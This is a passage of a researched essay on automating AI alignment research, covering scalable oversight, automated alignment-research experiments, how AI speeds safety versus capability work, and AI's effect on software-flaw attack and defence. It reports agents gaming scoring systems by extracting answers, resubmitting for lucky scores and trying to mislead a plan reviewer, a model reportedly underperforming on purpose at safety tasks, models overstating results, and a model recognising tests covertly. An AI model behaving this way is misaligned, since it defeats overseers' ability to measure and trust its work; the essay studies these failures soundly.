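This complicates Carlsmith's plan, because empirical research can improve conceptual research only if people have already chosen sensible things to measure. They have done so for some problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on failures such as deception and flattery, which have public benchmarks, so checking a fix didn't depend on a person's opinion. People still had to judge that the benchmarks measured the right thing, but they had done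 so openly, and others could dispute their judgement. The plan looks sound for problems that people have already seen and described, but much less secure for those that will first appear in more capable models.

### Trusting what an AI learned on easier tasks

People rarely judge research only by reading it. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still ask who wrote it and who reviewed it. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, and thinks it explains why human alignment research seems easier to trust than AI's. A researcher usually has good reason to think that a human colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, but it's harder to get that kind of evidence about an AI.

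One approach is to study generalisation, meaning how an AI applies what it learned on some tasks to others. Developers would train an AI on work they can mark and rely on it to do equally well on work they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. This might work, since both tasks require understanding why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the AI will have learned to predict the results of bad tests. People also can't check whether the skill carried over, because they can't mark the harder task.

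Some people expect models to acquire good judgement just by training on a wider range of checkable tasks, and cite as evidence that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can tell good writing from bad, so developers could train models to write well directly. Success at writing is therefore poor evidence of how models will perform on tasks where human feedback is unreliable.

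Carlsmith suggests a partial test. If people can check answers to physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not level three, they can train an AI on level one and see how it does on level two. Good results would be some evidence of how it would do on level three. With AI labour, researchers could repeat this for thousands of skills and look for patterns in when it works. This is probably the best evidence of this kind available, but all of it would come from problems that people could check.

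Irving doubts that such patterns will hold once models pass human ability, and he expects an abrupt change at that point. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that more capable models would surely apply a rule against racist statements more widely. Irving agreed that they might, but thought AI companies rely on this too heavily.

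Later experiments give some support to both of them. Irving described work in which training on good behaviour in some areas improved behaviour in others, as well as the insecure-code experiment, in which the model also began to praise dictators. Researchers lack a theory that predicts whether training in one area will improve or worsen behaviour in others. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to address this: understand generalisation well enough to predict it, or find a better way to mark the hard tasks.

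### Using AI to judge AI

Attempts to get better at judging AI's work are called scalable oversight. The simplest help human judges, for example by training them or by requiring an AI to point out the decisions its result depends on. Bowkis and colleagues think these methods are worth having but not enough, so researchers have also tried using AI to break a question that people can't judge into smaller ones that they can.

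In debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Suppose one claims that a long argument for a model's safety is sound, and the other points to a step it thinks is wrong. They argue about that step, then about smaller and smaller parts of it, until they reach a question simple enough for the judge to decide without understanding the whole argument. The method works if false claims are harder to defend than true ones because an honest debater can always find the flaw.

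In experiments with people, debate did not always lead the judge to the right answer. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had human debaters argue about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but a dishonest debater could still win with an argument so long and vague that neither side could say where it went wrong. If the honest debater said there was surely a mistake somewhere, the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a mistake could point to it. Irving said in June 2026 that researchers had no good solution to this problem, which they call obfuscated arguments, and that it could affect any method of scalable oversight. AI debaters also lost accuracy after a few exchanges, so researchers could learn little from experiments with them about how superintelligent debaters would perform.

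Bowkis and colleagues describe further problems that arise even when nobody is dishonest. Some of the smaller questions remain matters of judgement, such as how much we can learn about a new model from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned one. Experts may disagree, and a wrong answer can invalidate the whole assessment. Breaking up the question still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody has shown that they do in alignment research.

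The other problem is how to combine the answers. Existing methods mostly treat the whole as a logical argument that holds if its parts hold, but in a safety assessment each part is a probability. Suppose an assessment depends on ten claims, and judges correctly give each a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%, as with the chain of ten generations. Depending on how the claims are related, it could be anything from 50% to 95%, so the judges could be right about each probability and still not know whether to deploy the model.

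Carlsmith shares some of these doubts. He finds it hard to believe that ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however many debates they listened to. But he points out that for now people only need to evaluate research about as good as that of the best human experts, which should be a good deal easier than evaluating superhuman research.

Researchers can test how well these methods work on questions that somebody can already answer. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and seeing whether physicists from other fields can get the AI to reproduce them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments, some with non-experts working on questions that experts can settle, and others using finished research projects too recent for the model to have learned about. They also propose having one team prompt an AI to hide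 errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This should expose careless review methods, but it may be too easy a test, because the errors that survive optimisation pressure are likely to be ones that nobody would have thought to plant.

A more unusual proposal is to have an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Developers would score these studies by how well another AI, seeing only them, could predict the conclusions of the original research. People would then have much less to read and fewer results to combine. But if all the original research shared a mistake, a good condensation would preserve it.

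### Proofs as a second filter

Irving and his co-author Jacob Pfau have since begun to test their own response. In June 2026 they and others launched Resolution, a non-profit originally called Sequent that will invest heavily in automated alignment research. It plans to combine experiments with mathematical theory. Theory suggests experiments, their results correct the theory, and each gives people a different way to screen out false progress. Proofs and experiments tend to fail for different reasons, so a result that passes both has better evidence behind it than one that passes two experiments of the same kind.

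AI may also be better suited to theory than to most conceptual work, since people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. They can't check in the same way whether the theorem was worth proving. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they expect their own proofs to concern simplified models of AI rather than real systems. One aim is to show that a training method such as debate would make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training and certain assumptions about how the AI learns. Somebody would then have to judge whether those assumptions are close enough to the truth, so the founders would want experiments even after a formal proof. They write that they are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if none of the AIs is scheming, because any work that depends on research judgement will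 contain some mistakes that are very hard to catch.

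## Is AI speeding up safety research as much as research on making AI more capable?

Whether automated alignment research arrives in time depends partly on how fast capability research moves. AI assistants already help with both kinds of research. If they help capability researchers more, safety researchers may get less done before dangerous AI arrives than they would have without AI, as in the earlier arithmetic when s/c was low. By December 2026 there was evidence about both, most of it from the companies that build the models.

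### A weak teacher and a strong student

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 in which AI agents ran an alignment research project mostly by themselves. One co-author was Jan Leike, who had proposed something similar at OpenAI four years earlier. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People will face this problem if they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a small language model stood in for the people, and a model about eight times its size stood in for the more capable AI.

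The teacher labels the training examples and gets many of them wrong. With a poor training method, the student learns these mistakes too, but a good method lets it learn the intended task and do better than the teacher. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 70% after learning from the teacher has recovered half of the 20-point gap and scores 0.5.

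Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task where a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing results on a forum, and reached 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The comparison overstates the agents' advantage. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents had, and they were tuning old methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the test that produced the final score, so some of the 0.97 probably comes from selecting lucky attempts, though it would take a lot of luck to explain the whole difference.

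A better test is whether the methods work on data the agents never tried to improve on. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

The researchers also took one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method badly, and they tried only one method in one simple form. They also say that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they work with. A method that does this can do well in the original tests but fail on other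 data or models.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose it. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and patched the system, but the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

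Anthropic describes weak-to-strong supervision as unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective score. Still, it was an open research problem, and people needed much less time to understand the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing good tests of them.

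### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues extended this work in August 2026 to ten alignment failures with public benchmarks, including deception, flattery and unsafe compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about half an hour on one AI chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks.

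The design made several kinds of cheating harder. A method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on just one. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The scoring program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

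The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour, they helped with almost every failure. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

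For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had one attempt each and couldn't see how well it worked, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The costs may be more informative. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150, so five agents working for two days cost less than one researcher working for eight hours, excluding the computing power for training.

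In another comparison, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. But Wen and colleagues had found that giving each agent a different starting direction helped a lot, so it isn't clear how much human guidance contributes, even on problems where results can be scored. In both experiments, though, people chose the problem and decided how to measure success.

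Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 training datasets and found one, with only 2,400 examples, that brought the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

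This result is much better than the failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4, but the agent was trying to raise its score on that very audit, which covered only the ten failures. Anthropic's own training has to address many other failures. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the further training on other tasks that a model normally goes through before release.

The monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the reported methods came from a confirmed case of cheating. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the suspicious cases, so the review may have missed tricks that the model doesn't recognise as cheating.

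The paper's first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which is about what the evidence supports.

### A safety benchmark that nobody has built

Capability researchers have several benchmarks of how well AI does AI research, and some data companies sell tasks for training AI to do it. Safety researchers have tests of particular skills, such as auditing a model for hidden behaviour. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposed in November that safety researchers also build a large general benchmark. AISafetyResearchBench has not been built yet, so there are no results from it.

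A benchmark like this could show researchers which tasks they can delegate to which model, and AI companies might compete for the top score. It might also reveal a model that is oddly bad at safety research compared with its other abilities. According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. If models do this often, they will speed up safety work less than they could, and measurements of the speed-up will also be too low. People would have to fix this behaviour before they could fully benefit from the models' abilities.

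As frmsaul recognises, people would still have to decide which metrics are worth improving, though delegating the rest of the work could give them more time to do so.

### AI inside a capability laboratory

The most detailed figures on capability research come from *Research acceleration*, a report OpenAI published in September 2026 on how its researchers use AI. At the start of the year, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, agents across the research organisation were contributing 3.1 working days of effort for every working day of human labour, and researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI concluded that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

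A second report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, estimated how often agents finished tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on agents.

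These figures don't measure how much AI speeds up research. An agent that completes half of its tasks might double a team's output, or barely change it if people spend the time saved checking which tasks succeeded. Researchers also change which tasks they delegate as they learn what agents can do. If they delegate harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate will understate the progress. OpenAI itself doesn't expect the overall pace of research to increase as quickly as these measures.

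The figures also cover OpenAI's whole research organisation, which does both safety and capability work. They are evidence about capability research mainly because most research at a company like OpenAI is capability research.

AI agents did less well in an outside test of a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method.

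Comparing Epoch AI's result with that of Wen and colleagues may overstate how much better AI is at safety research than at capability research. Agents far exceeded the human score in Wen's safety study and fell far short of it in Epoch AI's capability study, but much of this difference comes from the human standards used. Wen's agents had to beat a week of tuning by two people, while Epoch AI's had to match a successful invention that the evaluators had picked after the fact from everything the field had produced.

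PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can make a model more capable through further training, is a closer match for the work of Chen and colleagues. In August 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Locus, a system from the startup Intology, had beaten the benchmark's human baseline when given enormous computing power. Agents have thus outdone a human baseline at further training for both safety and capability, so there is no obvious sign that safety lags on this narrow kind of task.

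### What the fall in pretraining loss shows

Models may provide better evidence than researchers' habits. Before a company teaches a model to be useful, it trains the model to predict vast amounts of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of this measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

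In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed data for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The data covered the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. It then fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, although the usual relationship between computing power and loss would have implied a slowdown.

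If AI agents had caused this, it would be strong evidence that the capabilities feedback loop is already running fast. But the commenter gw (2026) argues for a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March in similar terms. The fix also let OpenAI quickly use computing power that it could not exploit before.

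OpenAI's September report supports gw on the timing. The break in the trend came in February, but agents' total working time did not overtake human working time in OpenAI's research organisation until June. Most researchers were still using agents modestly when the jump began, so agents are unlikely to have caused the first part of it. They may have contributed to the later part, but the data can't separate the two parts.

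Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. It leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn through reinforcement learning to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Two broader indexes of capability show no break in their trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR note of 5 December. METR tentatively explains the mismatch between loss and these indexes by suggesting that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

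So c, the factor by which AI speeds up capability research, remains uncertain even at the company that has published most about it. Measuring it may get harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also writing for METR, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to test as they improve.

### Does automation favour capabilities?

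Some people think the answer is predictable without better measurements. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research, mainly because capability gains are easier to score.

When a task has a score, agents can try hundreds of variations and keep what works, and developers can use the score as a reward when they train the next agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Nobody has an equivalent score for whether a model would refuse to seize power. Alignment researchers also face questions that capability researchers can mostly ignore, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

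Lermen adds that a model can fake good behaviour but not mathematical ability. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model, probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, though it mentioned this in only about 1%. Misbehaviour rose modestly when researchers suppressed the internal signal. A safety score may therefore partly measure how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

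Lermen slightly overstates the contrast, since agents do fake good performance. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents got high scores by reading off the answers, and in Epoch AI's, they exaggerated their success. But people usually discover false capability gains soon after they start using a model, because it fails at the work. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test might go undetected as long as it has nothing to gain by misbehaving.

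The best reply to Lermen is that a lot of safety work is ordinary machine-learning research. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced flattery mostly by retraining a model on its own better answers, and reduced power-seeking mostly by training it to prefer some responses to others. Capability researchers routinely use the same techniques. An agent that gets better at running experiments, finding bugs or comparing training methods will be more useful to both groups, even though their goals differ.

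Safety research may even have an advantage, because some of its experiments need much less computing power. Each of Chen and colleagues' methods took half an hour of training on one chip, so agents could try hundreds. The largest pretraining runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. Clever agents can make better use of such a run, but they still have to wait for its result. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other obstacles disappear.

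This advantage could be temporary. Chen and colleagues worry that the more serious failures will appear only when models work on their own for days, and that researchers will need many such runs to see them at all. Alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, because useful feedback on capability comes sooner. Agents would also have no benchmark to work towards for failures that are new or very rare.

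The answer depends largely on which safety problems remain. If developers mostly need to reduce known kinds of bad behaviour, the experiments so far suggest that AI could help safety about as much as capability. But if they mostly need to judge how a more powerful model will act in situations nobody can test, Lermen is probably right. Even then, his argument doesn't show that automating safety research is a bad idea. If AI will be late to help with safety by default, that could be a reason to work harder on getting that help sooner.

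### The work that still needs people

AI could be equally good at safety and capabilities research and still speed up capabilities research much more, if safety research contains more work that only people can do.

Suppose that people must do a fraction h of the work in a field at their old speed, and that AI does the rest k times as fast. If nothing overlaps, the whole job takes h + (1 − h)/k as long as before, and the speed-up is

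1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose that 20% of safety research and 5% of capability research can only be done by humans, and that AI does the rest 100 times as fast. Safety research then takes 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of the time it took before, which makes it 4.8 times as fast. Capability research takes 0.05 + 0.95/100 = 0.0595 of the time it took before, which makes it 16.8 times as fast. The 20% and 5% are assumptions, and nobody knows the real shares.

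| How much faster AI does its share | Safety research, 20% human (assumed) | Capability research, 5% human (assumed) | s/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.88 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 16.8 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 19.6 | 0.25 |

The gap between the two speed-ups is small at first and grows as AI gets faster. If a company measured both when AI was only doubling the speed of the work it did, it would find them nearly equal and might conclude that safety research was keeping up. If AI then became much faster while humans still did the same shares of the work, safety researchers would finish only about 30% as much work before dangerous AI arrived as they would have if nobody had used AI.

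Beyond a certain point, faster AI barely speeds up safety research. If people still account for 20% of the work, making AI 1,000 times faster rather than 100 times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 4.8 to 5.0 times. Cutting the human share to 10% while keeping AI at 100 times would raise it to 9.2 times. People trying to speed up safety research should therefore probably focus less on making agents faster and more on which steps still have to wait for a person.

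Adding people would also help, if they could divide the human work among them. With four times as many people, safety research in the example would go 17.2 times as fast as the original team, slightly faster than capability research. This wouldn't work for judgements that have to be made one after another, like the long chains in Soares's example.

Some evidence suggests that the human share is substantial even in capability research. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed in the six months before its September report needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what researchers used agents for. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time. If we assume that capability research is also 20% human, its estimated speed-up is the same as for safety research.

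The share depends partly on how much people decide to check. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens, or fragments of words, every day. A thousand people reading full time would get through roughly 100 million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of that output. Everyone will have to rely on summaries and samples, and a team under pressure can read even less. Capability researchers can often check less without much harm, because they discover that an idea is bad when they train the next model. Safety researchers who check less will also appear to go faster, but some of their apparent progress may contain the hidden errors that Bowkis and colleagues warn about.

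### The comparison that is missing

No study has yet measured how much AI speeds up safety research and capability research on comparable tasks in the same organisation. The existing results are in different units, so dividing one by another doesn't give s/c. Wen and colleagues measured how much of a gap between two models agents closed, Chen and colleagues measured how soon agents surpassed a human idea, OpenAI counted how many tasks agents finished, and Epoch AI measured how much of a known improvement agents rediscovered.

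Better tests of AI agents working alone won't fill the gap. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models through 153 attempts to speed up the training of a small language model, some lasting eight days. The results are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how much faster a laboratory of human researchers works when it uses them.

AI companies have most of the information needed to properly compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research. OpenAI already sorts its researchers' use of agents by stage of work, from deciding what to study to communicating results, and could also sort it by whether the project was about safety. The main obstacle is that nobody requires companies to do this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on the automation of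 AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that recent transparency laws don't focus on this automation.

A company could pair safety and capability projects of similar size, then randomly assign some pairs to work with agents and others without. It would have to count the time people spent checking the agents' work, and see months later which results had held up. Some projects would be hard to match, since a safety team may have no equivalent of a faster training run. The company would also need to repeat the comparison with each new generation of models, because the table above suggests that a ratio close to 1 this year could be well below 1 next year.

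## Does AI help defenders of computer systems more than attackers?

Few protective uses of AI have results that outsiders can even partly count. Defending computer systems is one of them, because repairs to widely used software often leave a public record. But attackers can find flaws with the same models that defenders use.

Whether such models make people safer depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard attacking is compared with defending, given the technology both sides have. One common measure is how much an attacker has to spend to overcome each dollar of defence. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that this ratio can change just because both sides spend more.

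A wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because attackers can go around the shorter wall. France didn't extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much. In their models, as both sides spend more, attackers benefit at first because they can exploit gaps, but defenders benefit later because they can close them.

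This doesn't happen in every kind of conflict. When missiles attack a ship, some of the ship's interceptors miss, so adding both missiles and interceptors probably means more hits. But Garfinkel and Dafoe find the pattern for "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. AI makes it much cheaper to look for flaws, which has the same effect as both sides looking harder.

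### A program with 100 flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. Defenders immediately repair every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they found and the defenders missed, which on average number

100 × p × (1 − p)

With weak tools (p = 0.1), attackers find ten flaws, but defenders have already repaired one of them, which leaves nine usable. If both sides' tools improve to p = 0.5, attackers have 25 usable flaws. At p = 0.9, attackers find 90 flaws, but defenders have already repaired 81 of them, which again leaves nine. At p = 0.99, the number of usable flaws falls to about one.

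If defenders immediately repair every flaw they find, better tools therefore help attackers until p reaches 0.5 and help defenders after that. If defenders repair only a share r of the flaws they find, attackers can use 100 × p × (1 − r × p) flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | If they repair 90% | If they repair half |
|---|---|---|---|
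| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 17 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 11 | 50 |

The 90% column also describes an organisation with a tenth of its flaws in old equipment that nobody can update. This equipment matters little when tools are weak, but at p = 0.99 it accounts for almost all the flaws that attackers can use. The last column is worse for defenders, because if they repair half or less of the flaws they find, every improvement in the tools helps attackers. Slow repairs also leave flaws open to attackers until somebody installs them.

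New code adds new flaws. If AI helps developers write five times as much code of the same quality, the program has 500 flaws instead of 100, and at p = 0.9 attackers have 45 to exploit instead of nine. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win decisively only if defenders can find most flaws faster than developers add new ones. Developers can search their code before releasing it, which gives them an advantage over attackers.

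The two sides may also have different tools. If defenders find 90% of 100 flaws and attackers find 50%, attackers can use five. If those rates are reversed, attackers can use 45. If attackers use AI to find 90% while defenders still work by hand and find 10%, attackers can use 81. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that organisations that are slow to adopt new defences face this kind of imbalance. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result offers no reassurance to a company that doesn't invest in defence at all.

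The example assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, which is probably too pessimistic. If both sides use similar AI models, they may tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case where these are exactly the same, attackers never find a flaw that defenders miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the flaws found by automated tools may well overlap more than those found by human searchers, so they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

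Another is too optimistic, because counting flaws makes a single remaining flaw look harmless. One flaw may be all attackers need, and at p = 0.99, with every discovery repaired, they still have at least one usable flaw about 63% of the time. But attackers often need more than one. Stuxnet, the attack on an Iranian nuclear plant, used four zero days in Windows, and at p = 0.99 attackers would have four or more usable flaws only about 2% of the time. Defenders who put several barriers in an attacker's way can therefore do well long before they have found every flaw.

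### How good are present tools?

In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. Together, the seven teams' systems found 86% of the planted flaws and repaired 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair and also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

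The tools were impressive engineering, but it's less clear that they would have made anyone safer. Suppose attackers had equally good tools and found flaws independently of defenders. With the semi-final tools, attackers would have found 37% of the flaws and defenders would have left 75% unrepaired, so attackers could have used about 28% of them. With the tools from the final, attackers would have found 86% and defenders would have left 32% unrepaired, which also gives about 28%. The rates of finding and repairing flaws both more than doubled, but the share that attackers could use stayed about the same. Further improvement would favour defenders, if they could keep up the repairs.

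Real software probably has more undiscovered flaws than these figures suggest. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the browser maker Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The two searches may also have differed in effort, but the earlier one must have missed many flaws, and nobody knows how many the later one missed. It would be a good sign for defenders if a much stronger model searched a well-maintained program and found almost no new flaws.

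Benchmarks can't settle whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, because they use flaws that somebody has already found. They do show how fast the tools are improving. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

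### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders better tools than attackers had. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software got access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic would not release publicly because no company had good enough safeguards against misuse. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted defenders to find as many flaws as possible first.

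In the first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The count comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic thinks the real effect is at least five times as large. Outsiders can't check either number because partners don't publish flaws they haven't repaired.

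The open-source part of the project is easier to examine. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had repaired 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs. The systems in DARPA's competition needed 45 minutes, but no volunteer had to read and accept their work.

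The backlog then grew. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of possible flaws in Anthropic's public figures rose from 26,153 to 37,966, while the number marked as repaired rose from 202 to 217. Patrick Garrity, who has tracked the project for the security company VulnCheck, compares these figures in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and calls this a staggering failure.

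Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a repair rate of about 0.6%, but this is too harsh, because maintainers hadn't yet heard about most of the flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told maintainers about 4,866 flaws that were still open, besides the 217 repaired, so maintainers had repaired about 4% of those they knew about. Even this may be too low, because Anthropic made most of these entries public after early September, so many of the reports may have been recent, and its list misses some repairs that maintainers make without an announcement. Garrity has counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the list marks as repaired.

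Still, these figures give no reason to think that volunteers repair anywhere near half of what AI finds for them. Progress is now limited by how fast people can review possible flaws and fix real ones. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000. It began to offer unreviewed reports to projects that wanted them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he went through, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

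Companies that repair their own code do much better. Mozilla repaired all 271 flaws it reported in Firefox. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, used a weaker model than Mythos Preview to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The same improvement in AI could therefore make a browser safer and a neglected open-source library more dangerous, once attackers have similar models. Even before then, a long list of unrepaired flaws would be useful to attackers who stole it.

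Letting AI write the repairs would help with the backlog, but a repair can introduce a new flaw. According to a figure quoted by The Hacker News, roughly 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk. Somebody still has to check the repair, as with AI's alignment research, although for a software repair a test can often show whether the original flaw is gone.

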